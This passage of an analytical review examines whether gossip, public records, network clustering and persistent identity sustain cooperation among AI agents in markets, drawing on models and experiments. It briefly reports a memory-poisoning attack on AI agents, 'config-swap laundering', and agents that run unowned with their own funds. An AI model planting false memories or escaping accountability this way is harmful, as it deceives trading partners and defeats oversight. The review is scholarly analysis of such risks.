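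The result for private monitoring is less general than it looks because its proof assumes that agents respond only to public information when they deal with others. This assumption rules out the contagion that sustained cooperation in Ali and Miller's model. The game also never ends and no pair meets twice, so it needs an unlimited supply of agents. In a small market where the same agents meet repeatedly, cooperation might survive without public information.

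The proof for gossip also has a gap. In its strategy, donors refuse to help anyone reported for refusing, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. As under image scoring, a donor with a good reputation would lose it by refusing a cheat, so it would do better to help. Simple standing fixes this because refusing a cheat doesn't harm the donor's reputation. A donor that refuses a good recipient then saves c but loses b a round later, so the condition is still γ ≥ c/b.

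Even when the condition holds, universal refusal is also an equilibrium. We can't tell from theory which outcome LLM agents will reach, so Zhu and colleagues ran the game with eight models. They instructed every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and set γ at 0.99. In the gossip condition, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short message to a permanent log that every agent could read. The table shows how often donors helped in the game without a known end, averaged over five runs.

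| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

With gossip, average cooperation rose from about 6% to 86%. The results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, but all eight models cooperated more with gossip than without it.

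The prompts may explain part of this increase. When gossip was on, donors read that the recipient would publish a permanent message about their choice, visible to all future agents. A model could have responded to the idea of being watched without working out how a bad reputation would hurt it later. The games with a known end help to separate these explanations, because gossip was public there too but in theory a good reputation could bring no benefit. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help in those games, whereas some of the chat models often helped. The reasoning models also tended to cooperate more as γ rose. They seem to have responded to the incentives, while some of the chat models may have helped regardless of them.

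The log's content also mattered, since a report that reaches everyone is of little use if its readers don't know what it means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which digit was good. Even then, several models did worse than with written gossip.

These experiments show that LLM agents can cooperate without any clustering, but the experiments were short and all eight models are old, dating from 2024 or 2025. Donors who always refused ended with an image score of −4, so each agent made only four decisions as a donor, although agents were told the rounds would continue indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues also didn't vary the network, so we can't tell whether triangles would have helped the models that fell well short of full cooperation.

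### Changing how far news travels

If reach matters, cooperation should increase as news travels further. Wu and Silva (2026) varied that distance in *Gossip Agents*. Their agents are programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. Each agent forms opinions of those it observes, then averages them with the opinions of all agents within a set distance, the broadcast radius. A radius of zero keeps opinions private, and an unlimited radius shares them with everyone.

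In one game, 15 agents sit at three tables of five and play a prisoner's dilemma with everyone at their table. The program reshuffles the tables every round. Agents without reputations learned to cheat, while agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Cooperation reached almost the same level whether the radius was 5, 10 or unlimited, but it took longest with the unlimited radius.

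Wu and Silva suggest that the agents in this game hardly needed gossip. An agent shares a table with four of the other 14 agents each round, so after ten rounds there is a 97% chance that it has met any particular one of them. Each training episode lasted 1,000 rounds. Wu and Silva don't report results for this game with a radius of zero, which would have shown whether the agents needed gossip.

In Harvest, the second game, reach had some effect. Ten agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain and stop growing wherever agents have picked them all. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Without reputations, agents learned to strip the field, and their average return fell to about 50 apples. With reputations, it rose above 110 even when opinions stayed private. Returns rose further with the radius, and agents left more apples for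 later in the episode.

Sharing opinions with everyone also made the returns less equal. Wu and Silva attribute this to agents with bad reputations becoming targets for everyone, so they spend more time out of play and have fewer chances to recover. Sharing opinions only locally kept most of the gains without making the returns less equal.

These results support the claim that reputation promotes cooperation more clearly than the claim that reach does, because each agent learns with a bonus or penalty equal to its average reputation in the whole population, at every radius. A bad reputation therefore lowers an agent's reward even when nobody has shared an opinion. In the prisoner's dilemma, this adjustment alone is enough to make cooperation the better choice. If everyone else cooperates, a steady cheater earns 3 − 1 = 2 per round and a steady cooperator earns 2 + 1 = 3. A stricter test would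 let reputation affect an agent only through how others treat it. Wu and Silva also assume that all agents report their opinions truthfully.

*Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (Majewski and Giardini, 2024) includes no such bonus. Its simulation, GODS, has 16 to 36 agents, each a cooperator or a cheater. The agents play the trust game, and cooperators withhold trust from agents with bad reputations. In one version, all agents know the average of everyone's experience with each agent. In the other, gossip passes from agent to agent through networks of friendships and dislikes recorded in real organisations, and whether an agent passes it on depends on whether it likes or dislikes the listener and the agent being discussed.

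Cooperators earned more than cheaters in 43% of runs with full information, but in only 31% with local gossip, because they often couldn't identify the cheaters. A simpler form of gossip, which spread through the network without the social rules of the realistic version, did little better. In this model, the main advantage came from full information, and a modest increase in reach made little difference.

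Local gossip nevertheless increased the population's total earnings. Cooperators who knew less about others were more willing to trust strangers, and every act of trust tripled the amount handed over. On average, each cooperator earned about half a unit more under local gossip than under full information, and each cheater earned about eight more. Whether wider reach is an improvement therefore depends on whether we care more about total earnings or about cooperators doing better than cheaters. The agents in GODS also never change type, so a bad reputation can deprive cheaters of business but can't make them behave better.

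The amount of gossip matters as well as its range. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, Giardini and Vilone (2016) link agents to groups but not to each other, so the network contains no triangles. Each cooperator pays 1 into its group, and every member, including the cooperator, receives 0.85, so contributing leaves the cooperator 0.15 worse off. Each group has some permanent members, who fill the remaining places with agents of good reputation where they can. Strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation.

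Cooperation died out without gossip. Groups of four needed at least five rounds of play and gossip per generation for cooperators to win, while groups of 20 needed only two. The last round of gossip in each generation comes too late to affect anyone, so the small groups needed four useful rounds of gossip and the large groups needed one. An agent hears about 50 messages per round, so this amounts to roughly 200 messages per agent in small groups and 50 in large ones. The population was 200, so agents in small groups needed to hear about one message for every agent they might have to judge.

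Giardini and Vilone attribute the difference to agents in large groups learning about more of the other agents. Payoffs may also contribute. When everyone cooperates, each member earns 2.4 in a group of four and 16 in a group of 20, so exclusion from a large group is a much heavier punishment.

When all group members were permanent, cooperation disappeared from groups of four even with five rounds of gossip, because nobody could act on what they had heard. Mistaking bad reports for good ones did more damage than the reverse, because it let cheaters into new groups. Cooperators in groups of four survived even when listeners mistook good reports for bad ones almost half the time.

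### Experiments with people

Human experiments give this view less support than the models do. To test Raub and Weesie's prediction that people cooperate more if news spreads, Corten and colleagues had 156 people play for 40 periods in 26 groups of six. Players in half the groups saw only their own results, while players in the other half saw everyone's.

Seeing everyone's results made no significant difference to cooperation. With this full information, cooperation was slightly lower in the first experiment and slightly higher in the second, and the pooled data showed almost no gap (p = 0.82). The model also predicts that full information increases cooperation the first time two people meet, because they should already fear for their reputations. In both experiments, first-time cooperation was lower instead, though not significantly.

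This null result counts more directly against the reach of information than against clustering, because only the information differed between the two conditions. An earlier experiment by Rapoport and colleagues did find that people cooperated more when they had information about others. Corten and colleagues estimated from its graphs that the difference was about 19 percentage points, and calculated that their own experiment was large enough to detect an effect of that size.

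Corten and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Their participants saw much more information than Rapoport's and may not have been able to process it. Mistakes could also have spread, since news of one accidental defection can turn several partners against a player. If mistakes did spread this way, groups with full information should differ more in how much they cooperate, with some cooperating well and others collapsing. They report this pattern in their second experiment (p = 0.05), but their table shows the reverse, probably because its columns are mislabelled.

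Another possible reason is that people had little need for reputations, because any two people in a group met about 16 times over the 40 periods and could punish each other directly. The LLM agents in ALIGN never met the same partner again, and public information made a large difference for them. A market where most deals are between strangers is closer to ALIGN in this respect.

People can also respond to cheats by leaving them. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, ran an experiment with 2,675 participants to separate the effect of leaving from that of reputation. According to Northwestern University's summary, cooperation was high when people could change partners, even if they didn't know anyone's reputation. It was just as high in fixed networks if people could treat each partner differently.

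These findings would suggest that people need neither triangles nor widespread information, only some way to respond to their own partners. But *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), by researchers who had run a similar experiment, objects that the "no reputation" condition still showed participants what others had done in the previous round. In their own laboratory experiment, people had judged each other by a combination of the last action and the average of all the actions they could see, so a condition that reveals the last action still gives people a reputation to judge by.

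In their laboratory experiment, the 243 participants started each session on a circle, linked to the two nearest people on each side, so C began at 1/2 in every condition. In each round they chose to cooperate or cheat, and afterward they could drop partners or propose new ones. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 20% when participants couldn't see past actions. It stayed at about 50% when they could see everyone's last action, and at about 60% when they could see the last three or five.

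Without records, people linked up with almost anyone, until about 85% of all possible links existed. A network that dense is full of triangles, yet its members mostly cheated. This is good evidence that clustering can't sustain cooperation among people who know nothing about each other. It is weaker evidence that records need to be public, because participants without records couldn't even tell which of their own partners had cheated them. Comparing no information with some information doesn't show how widely the information has to be shared.

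### Who keeps the record, and who believes it

A public record, unlike gossip between partners, needs someone to keep it. In ALIGN, the software stores every message permanently and gives every agent a copy. In a market, an operator would have to keep the record, and agents would depend on the operator not to lose reports or remove unfavorable ones about its best customers.

Cooperation also depends on victims filing reports. ALIGN's software requires a message after every deal, but Majewski and Giardini cite experiments with voluntary gossip in which people sent only a quarter to a half of the messages they could have. If victims report a fraction p of refusals and each report makes the refuser lose one later benefit, the condition for cooperation becomes p × γ ≥ c/b. When only a quarter of victims report, b must be at least four times c, even for very patient agents. Longer punishments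 could make up for missing reports, but they would also be harsher on agents reported by mistake.

In Zhu and colleagues' theory, a recipient earns the same whatever it says about the donor, so a victim gains nothing by reporting truthfully. A victim may care more about warning an agent it trades with, since it could suffer too if that agent loses money to the same cheat. Clustering might therefore lead victims to report more often, as well as help their reports reach other agents.

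Agents must also decide which reports to believe. Most of the models in ALIGN coped with two colluding liars, but an agent reading thousands of strangers' reports has never dealt with most of the agents that wrote them. It can check its partners' reports about others against what happens next, so triangles could be useful even where every agent can read every report. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found support for this in simulations of simple networks, where strategies that relied on information from triangles did better than strategies that used information from any source when direct reciprocity was absent or suffered from faulty memory.

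In GODS, the gossip network was independent of the trading network, so news often went to people who had no immediate use for it. Majewski and Giardini think local gossip might have supported cooperation more often if the two networks had overlapped. Local gossip performed poorly in GODS, but under conditions that made it hard for triangles to help.

Close groups can also repeat their own mistakes. Majewski and Giardini warn of an echo effect, in which members mostly confirm what the others already believe and find it hard to change a settled opinion. An agent that hears the same complaint from three partners may be hearing about only one partner's experience. A public record of who dealt with whom would let it check whether all three had dealt with the agent they complain about.

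## The case that persistent identity matters more than either

Gossip and public records both link an agent's past behavior to its name. A cheater that can change its name can escape its bad reputation, however many agents have heard about the cheating, so the threat of one doesn't deter it. On this view, market designers should address how easily agents can return under new names before they address clustering or how widely information spreads.

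In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out the consequences for online forums and auction sites. One of their examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a chat room. When the other members found her out, she took her stories to one support group after another.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick isolate the effect of identity by letting every player see the whole history of every name. In each round, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives, so a player lasts 1/α rounds on average. Players can change names for free, and nobody can then tell them from real newcomers.

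If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to keep everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous round, so nobody gains by cheating.

The same rule fails if players can change their names freely. A player that cheats and changes its name every round earns 2 from each cooperator, while an honest player earns 1. Collective punishment can stop this, because a new name doesn't help a cheater if everyone stops cooperating with everyone after a single cheat. But then one malicious player or one accidental cheat ends cooperation permanently. Forgiving versions, in which players resume cooperation after a while, also fail in a large population because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

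Making newcomers accept worse treatment in their first round does work. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats it. After that round, the newcomer counts as established.

The dues must be high enough that no established player wants to become a newcomer again. Suppose established players collect dues in a fraction d of rounds. A player that cheats when it should have cooperated gains 1. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next round, now under a new name. If it meets an established player, which also has probability 1 − α, and dues are payable, it gets −1 instead of 1. If it meets another newcomer, it misses the extra 1 that it could have collected itself. In a large population with few mistakes, cheating therefore doesn't pay if

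d × (1 − α) × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]

When players last ten rounds on average, established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 in its first round, instead of the 1 it would earn under permanent names. It later recovers half of the difference by cheating newcomers itself. Its net loss is 1/(2 − α), or about 0.53 out of the 10 it could have earned in its lifetime.

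Honest newcomers bear this loss because they look like returning cheats. The population as a whole loses α/(2 − α) of the payoff from full cooperation, which is 0.5% if players last a hundred rounds, 5% if they last ten and 14% if they last four. A market whose owners replace their agents every few weeks would therefore lose more from free names than one with stable membership.

Friedman and Resnick also prove that no equilibrium does much better than this in a large population with occasional mistakes. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers on average, or somebody would cheat and return as a newcomer. Imposing dues only after a round with a lot of cheating wouldn't deter anyone, because one more cheat hardly changes the total when thousands are playing. The least wasteful way to create the gap in earnings is to let established players take from newcomers, since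 part of what the newcomers lose goes to the established players. If newcomers instead prove themselves through low-stakes deals, the value of the larger deals is lost.

In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers are usually milder than being cheated. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first. A new AI agent could work for low fees, or wait for its money until the buyer has checked the work.

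### People distrust newcomers, but too little

Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested the effect of letting sellers erase their ratings for free. In Bonn, 288 students played the trust game as buyers and sellers for 20 rounds with changing partners. A buyer could invest up to 10 units per round. In two of the three conditions, buyers rated sellers after each deal and could see the ratings of any seller they met. In one of those two conditions, sellers could erase their ratings and reappear as new. Real newcomers also joined during the session, so buyers couldn't be sure whether a seller without ratings was a newcomer or had erased them.

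| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average investment, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |

Free resets removed slightly more than half of what ratings added to both investment and returns. The differences between permanent and erasable ratings are only weakly significant when each session counts as one observation (p = 0.09 for investment and 0.06 for returns). It is unclear whether erasable ratings raised investment compared with no ratings. But buyers saw the same kind of information with permanent and erasable ratings, so the gap between these conditions is good evidence that persistent identity matters separately from how widely information spreads.

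Buyers invested less in new sellers when ratings could be erased (4.88) than when they were permanent (7.38). They were right to be suspicious, because after the first round about 90% of the sellers marked as new had erased a record. Buyers lost 10% on average with the sellers who had erased a record but made 40% with real newcomers.

The penalty for being new was still too small to deter cheating. A seller with one more bad rating than good attracted an investment of only 3.29, so it gained by starting again, and most resets happened at that point. Sellers who collected more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 per round, compared with 18.39 for the better sellers. With permanent ratings, the two groups earned about the same. Buyers trusted newcomers too much to sustain Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, which requires resets to be unprofitable.

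### Charging for names

A market can also charge an entry fee for each name. If the fee is high enough to deter agents from starting over under new names, agents can trust newcomers from the start. Nobody has to judge who cheated, and the money isn't wasted, since somebody else receives it.

A single fee can't suit everyone. Friedman and Resnick imagine some players so wealthy that money matters to them only a hundredth as much as to the others. If players last ten rounds, a poor player can gain at most 10 from taking part, so it won't pay a fee above 10. A wealthy player feels a fee F as only 0.01F, and after cheating it has to pay again only if it stays for another round, which has a probability of 0.9. To offset a gain of 1 from cheating, the fee would have to be at least 111, which would exclude the poor players. A flat charge for registering an AI agent has the same weakness, since it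 would put off hobbyists long before it deterred a firm whose agents handle large sums.

Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one pseudonym per market, using a cryptographic signature that prevents it from seeing which pseudonym it has signed. People can still use ordinary pseudonyms, but other players don't trust those who do. Honest players therefore choose the permanent pseudonym, and cooperation is as high as with real names. In a market of AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue these identifiers to the agents' owners, because software can be copied and has no single lifetime.

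### A good reputation is worth stealing from

In Friedman and Resnick's model, every deal is worth the same, but in most markets a trusted agent attracts more and larger jobs, so it could also steal more. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this problem.

An agent's volume of business, v, rises with both its reputation level and the maturity of its record. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of the product of level and maturity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with a perfect reputation level but a maturity of 0.04 handles a fifth of the maximum volume.

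In each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats once:

- If it is honest, it earns a fee f per unit of volume. It also pays for the effort that goes into its work, which raises its future reputation.
- If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays a reset cost R and starts the next period with a poor reputation.

The market may also demand a stake of *s* per unit of volume, which a cheater forfeits and an honest agent gets back. The honest agent still loses *a* per unit staked in each period, because it could have used the money elsewhere.

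Leaving aside the cost of effort, an honest agent earns (f − as)v in one period and a cheater earns (θ − s)v − R. Cheating is the better choice for that period if

[θ − f − (1 − a)s] × v > R

Let the best-established agent have a volume of 1. Solving for s gives the stake at which it is indifferent:

s = (θ − f − R)/(1 − a)

Suppose the agent could steal half the money it handles (θ = 0.5), the fee is 0.05, the reset cost is 0.10 and the cost of capital is 0.02. The stake must then be (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.10)/0.98, or about 0.36. At this stake, the agent earns about 0.043 whether it cheats or not. Without a stake, it would earn 0.40 by cheating and 0.05 by being honest. If good work costs the agent another 0.02, the stake rises to about 0.38.

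The formula also shows why a better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat. With these numbers and no stake, cheating earns 0.45v more than honesty before subtracting the fixed reset cost of 0.10, so cheating is profitable within one period only if v is above 0.22. A little-known agent would spend more on a new identity than it gained from cheating, while the best-known agent would come out 0.35 ahead.

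A well-known agent also has more future business to lose, and the one-period comparison ignores this. Gatta and colleagues' full model adds it through the discount factor, β. They get their clearest result for markets where reputations change very slowly. An agent that stays honest then earns fees worth f/(1 − β) per unit of volume over its lifetime, while a cheat takes θ once. Without a stake, the temptation grows with reputation if

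θ > f/(1 − β)

and shrinks if θ is smaller. With a fee of 0.05, lifetime fees are worth 0.25 if β is 0.8 and 1 if β is 0.95. If an agent can steal half of what it handles, a better reputation therefore makes an impatient agent more tempted and a patient one less so. The dividing line is a β of 0.9.

An owner that plans to retire an agent next week has little reason to protect the agent's future fees, even if the owner is patient about everything else. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players don't know when they will leave. Owners of AI agents often do know, and they can exploit an agent's reputation just before they shut it down.

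Patience is not enough to keep an agent honest if it can easily start again under a new name. Suppose β is 0.95, there is no stake or reset cost, and newcomers get a tenth of the top volume. Lifelong honesty is then worth 1 to the best-established agent. If the agent cheats instead, it takes 0.5 now and can steal 0.05 in every later period by changing its name each time. Those later thefts are worth another 0.95 after discounting, for a total of 1.45.

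A reset cost of 0.10 reverses the ranking. Stealing 0.05 under each new name is no longer worthwhile, so a cheating agent would do best to cheat once and then trade honestly with a newcomer's volume of business. That is worth 0.5 − 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.50, half as much as staying honest. Giving newcomers less business can also deter cheating. If they get a hundredth of the top volume, cheating and resetting for free is worth only about 0.60 to the best-established agent, although agents with less than about a fifth of its volume would still rather cheat. These figures assume that a new identity gains little reputation over time, and starting again would be worth more if an agent could rebuild its business quickly.

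Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for reputations that change faster. More patience and larger stakes generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was the best choice. The result for slow-moving reputations was accurate when a single period counted for 0.1% of the agent's reputation, but became unreliable as that share rose to 10% or 20%.

In their model, an agent that cheats can lose less by keeping its old name than by being forced to restart. Suppose an agent with a perfect score and a full record cheats, and the market adds one terrible rating with a weight of 10%. Its score falls to 0.9 and its volume falls by only 5%. If it had to start again with a level and maturity of 0.01 each, its volume would fall by 99%. A permanent name is therefore a weak deterrent if the market averages a serious theft into thousands of good ratings, so deterrence requires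 a large punishment as well as a name that persists.

### Stakes as a deterrent

A stake works even on an agent that never intends to use its name again, because the agent has already handed over the money. A stake can therefore make up for a low reset cost. In the one-period formula, lowering the reset cost by 0.10 raises the stake needed for the best-established agent by about 0.10.

But Friedman and Resnick point out that a bond, unlike an entry fee, needs a central authority to decide who has cheated, while Gatta and colleagues assume that every cheater forfeits its stake. If only half of all thefts could be proved, the stake in the example above would have to rise from 0.36 to 0.35/(0.5 − 0.02), or about 0.73, so the agent would have to lock up more money than it could steal.

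Stakes also cost honest agents money in every period, whereas a cheater loses its stake only once. Over a lifetime, each unit of stake costs an honest agent a/(1 − β). With a capital cost a of 0.02, this is 0.4 if β is 0.95 but 2 if β is 0.99. A larger stake can then make cheating more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that larger stakes don't make honest agents cheat if reputations change slowly and the cost of capital is lower than the fee. They leave open what happens if it is higher.

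A stake may also lead honest agents to do worse work, because it makes additional business less profitable and so gives them less reason to put effort into their reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

### Resets in a clustered market

Clustering and reset costs can work together. Suppose an honest deal earns 1 and cheating earns 1.5, as in David-Barrett's model. A cheater with four partners cheats V of them on average before the others spot it, and then changes its name. It earns 1.5V from those victims, compared with V from the same number of honest deals. Cheating and resetting therefore earns more than honest dealing if the reset cost is below 0.5V.

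The table gives this threshold for different values of C, the clustering coefficient. The last column shows the threshold when there is also a public record that nine in ten partners read before dealing with an agent.

| C among the partners | Reset cost needed with gossip alone | Reset cost needed with gossip and a record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

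Clustering and publicity both lower the reset cost that a market needs, but neither can bring it below 0.5, because a cheater with a new name exploits at least one victim before anyone can report it. This is the best argument for putting identity first. If resets are free, a cheater earns 1.5 per meeting indefinitely, even in a market where everyone deals with everyone and reads every report.

Persistent identity can't replace information either. The threshold rises with V, and if nobody ever traced cheating to the cheater, no reset cost would be high enough to meet it.

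Most importantly, the example assumes that agents trust newcomers as much as anyone else. If they don't, the reset cost includes whatever a newcomer loses through distrust. Without clustering or a record, the dues would have to equal what a newcomer earns from two honest deals. At a C of 0.7, they could be about a third of that. So even where names are free, clustering can spare honest newcomers some of the loss that Friedman and Resnick describe.

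The example also assumes that a cheater with a new name finds four partners immediately and loses no time to refusals. If each refusal takes up a meeting in which the cheater could have earned 1 honestly, then at a C of 0.7 it does best by changing its name after every victim. A reset cost of 0.5 is then enough.

The riskiest assumption is again that the cheater meets its partners one at a time. If it cheated a hundred customers at once, the reset cost would have to be 50 to remove the gain, and no market could charge every newcomer that much. A stake of 0.5 per open job would also remove the gain, and a newcomer with one job would deposit only 0.5.

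### Three kinds of replacement

Replacing an agent can mean three things. Its controller may register a new identity, which is the identity reset discussed so far. The controller may instead keep the identity but put a new model or prompt behind it. Or the agent may keep its identity and model but lose its memory of other agents.

Wiping an agent's memory mostly helps other agents that cheat. An agent that forgets who cheated it can fall for the same cheat again, and it can no longer warn its partners. If each partner has an even chance of losing its memory before it can pass on a warning, a C of 0.7 protects the partners only as well as a C of 0.35 would. The expected number of victims rises from 1.4 to 2.3, and the reset cost needed to deter cheating rises from 0.71 to 1.17. The cheater benefits much as if it had changed its name. A public record limits the damage because an agent that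 lost its memory can read it again.

Memories can also change without disappearing. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites an attack that planted false memories in AI agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. An agent with a planted memory might refuse an honest partner or vouch for a cheat.

Their main concern, however, is a change of model or prompt behind an old identity. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering". It need not be deliberate, since cloud providers routinely update the models behind a service without notice. An agent with three thousand good ratings for cleaning tables may have earned them all with a model it no longer runs.

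An agent that takes a new identity loses its bad record but may behave as before, while an agent whose model is replaced keeps its good record but may behave differently. Raising the reset cost therefore doesn't prevent model swaps, and may even encourage them by making an established identity more valuable to anyone who can take it over.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes agents that outlive the software that runs them. It defines an agent by its stored identity, memory and code, and treats the model as a replaceable part, so that a new model does not make a new agent. A personal assistant could move from a laptop to a server, switch models and finish the task it had started, and its user would still regard it as the same agent.

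A stored identity is weak evidence that an agent still behaves the same way, which is what matters to a customer. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave 16 invented identities to each of three GPT-5.6 models. The models correctly named the agent's predecessor in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one when asked for a short self-description that included where the agent came from. An agent can evidently store a fact about itself without using it. The test compared separately installed agents and did not follow one agent through a change of model, so it does not show how much the agent's behavior would change.

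One remedy is to tie an agent's identity to the software it runs. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes an identity that includes cryptographic fingerprints of the agent's program, model weights, prompt and permissions, along with a verified user or institution responsible for the agent. At startup, the agent must prove that its code and settings match the registered ones. Later changes produce new versions of the same identity.

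It is hard to decide how much reputation a new version of an agent should inherit. Hu and colleagues suggest that any change should trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation, though they admit that it is unclear how small a change should count. If every update caused a reset, an honest owner would have to rebuild the agent's reputation after each fix, and might put off fixing faults. But without any resets, an owner could still swap in a different agent without losing reputation. Since the proposed identity also names the responsible user, a market could keep separate records for the owner and the current version, and reset only the version's record.

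### Can reputation apply to such agents at all?

Hu and colleagues go further and call reputation "structurally inapplicable" to agents built on language models. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs, including a lasting identity, consistent behaviour, memory, a costly identity and sensitivity to punishment. People more or less meet these conditions because each has one body that persists and suffers. Language-model agents have interchangeable parts, personas that a prompt can change and memories that their operators can erase, and they can be copied any number of times. Hu and colleagues argue that punishing such an agent teaches it nothing lasting, because its weights stay the same and the lesson is lost with its context.

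This argument is convincing when ratings are used as predictions. If an operator can change the model without telling anyone, an agent's past conduct may be a poor predictor of its conduct on the next job, even with many ratings from honest raters. More clustering or a wider reach would only spread the outdated information.

The argument is less convincing about deterrence. In Friedman and Resnick's model and in Gatta and colleagues', a bad reputation deters by reducing future income, so nobody has to feel ashamed. Whoever chooses the agent's model and instructions, usually its owner, has to care about that income. If a swap to a cheaper model ruins the agent's ratings, the owner loses business. Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. Companies have no bodies either, and Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation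 works because its owners and staff suffer if it fails. That reasoning also applies to an AI agent with an owner.

An agent with frozen weights can also respond to a threat. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, language-model agents helped far more often when they knew that others would read about their conduct. The prospect of a bad reputation in the prompt was enough to change their behavior with no retraining, so an agent can avoid punishment even if it has never learned from one.

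Hu and colleagues also overstate how much free names harm cooperation. They write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses, and that punishing all newcomers would destroy the market. But Friedman and Resnick found that players who last ten rounds keep about 95% of the payoff from full cooperation, even if names cost nothing. Wibral's buyers still made a profit of 36%, though they failed to impose high enough dues.

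Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reputation. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but they call this economic regulation. They also accept that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated societies of AI agents, works, but they attribute this to its stable identities and configurations and the absence of attackers. A market can try to create some of these conditions by verifying owners, registering versions and requiring deposits.

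Their claim is strongest for agents that nobody is responsible for. Hu and colleagues expect more of these as agents create other agents or keep running after their owners abandon them, and point to some that already control their own funds. If such an agent doesn't plan for future income, neither a permanent name nor a high reset cost will deter it. A stake might not deter it either, but the market could at least use the money to compensate the victims.

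## Whether networks of AI agents cooperate more when clustered

A direct test of whether clustering promotes cooperation would place the same AI agents in networks that differ only in clustering, let the agents share reputations, and compare how much they cooperate. No published experiment with language-model agents appears to do all of this, but several do part of it. Most of these vary the network but give agents no way to warn each other. Another lets agents gossip but also lets them choose their partners, so the network changes as they play.

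### The least clustered network cooperated most

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, put 50 agents into four networks with almost the same number of links. All the agents ran on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, and each had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In each of 20 rounds, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma with every partner and could treat each one differently. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two cheaters earned 1 each, and a lone cheater earned 5 while its partner earned nothing. Before each choice, the agent read its own history with that partner, the partner's personality type, and the share of its partners that had cooperated in the previous round.

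In the regular network, every agent has four partners. The two small-world networks are the circle described earlier with some links moved to random places, a tenth of them in one network and half in the other. In the scale-free network, a few hubs have many partners and most agents have few.

Cooperation was highest in the regular network, which Qiu describes as a lattice. Qiu attributes this to the network's high clustering, which supposedly lets groups of cooperators protect each other. The measurements in the paper's appendix don't fit this explanation.

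| Network | C | Average path length | Links where both agents cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.090 | 3.04 | 47.8% |
| Small-world, a tenth of links moved | 0.343 | 3.64 | 45.6% |
| Small-world, half of links moved | 0.138 | 2.97 | 36.7% |
| Scale-free | 0.261 | 2.50 | 42.0% |

The most cooperative network was the least clustered and was probably not a lattice. The original circle has a clustering coefficient (C) of 0.5, and with 50 agents its average path is about 6.6 links. A square grid that wraps around at the edges has no triangles, so its C is 0. Random links among 50 agents with four partners each usually give a C below 0.1 and an average path of about three links, which matches Qiu's figures.

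The two small-world networks do fit the view that clustering promotes cooperation. The same procedure produced both, and the more clustered one had 9 percentage points more cooperation. Even in this comparison, C was not the only difference, because moving links also shortened the paths between agents and gave some agents more partners than others.

Qiu repeated the comparison with other random seeds, with 100 and 300 agents, and with small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Agents always cooperated most in the regular network, less in the lightly rewired small-world network, and least in the heavily rewired one, so this order is unlikely to be due to chance. But if Qiu generated the regular network in the same way each time, it was also the least clustered each time, so clustering can't be the main reason its agents cooperated most.

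How evenly partners are distributed may explain cooperation better than clustering does. In the regular network, every agent has four partners. The numbers become slightly unequal when a tenth of the links are moved, more unequal when half are moved, and most unequal in the scale-free network. In the two repeats with new seeds and the two with more agents, cooperation fell with each increase in inequality. However, the scale-free network ranked third for cooperation in the original run and first with Gemma.

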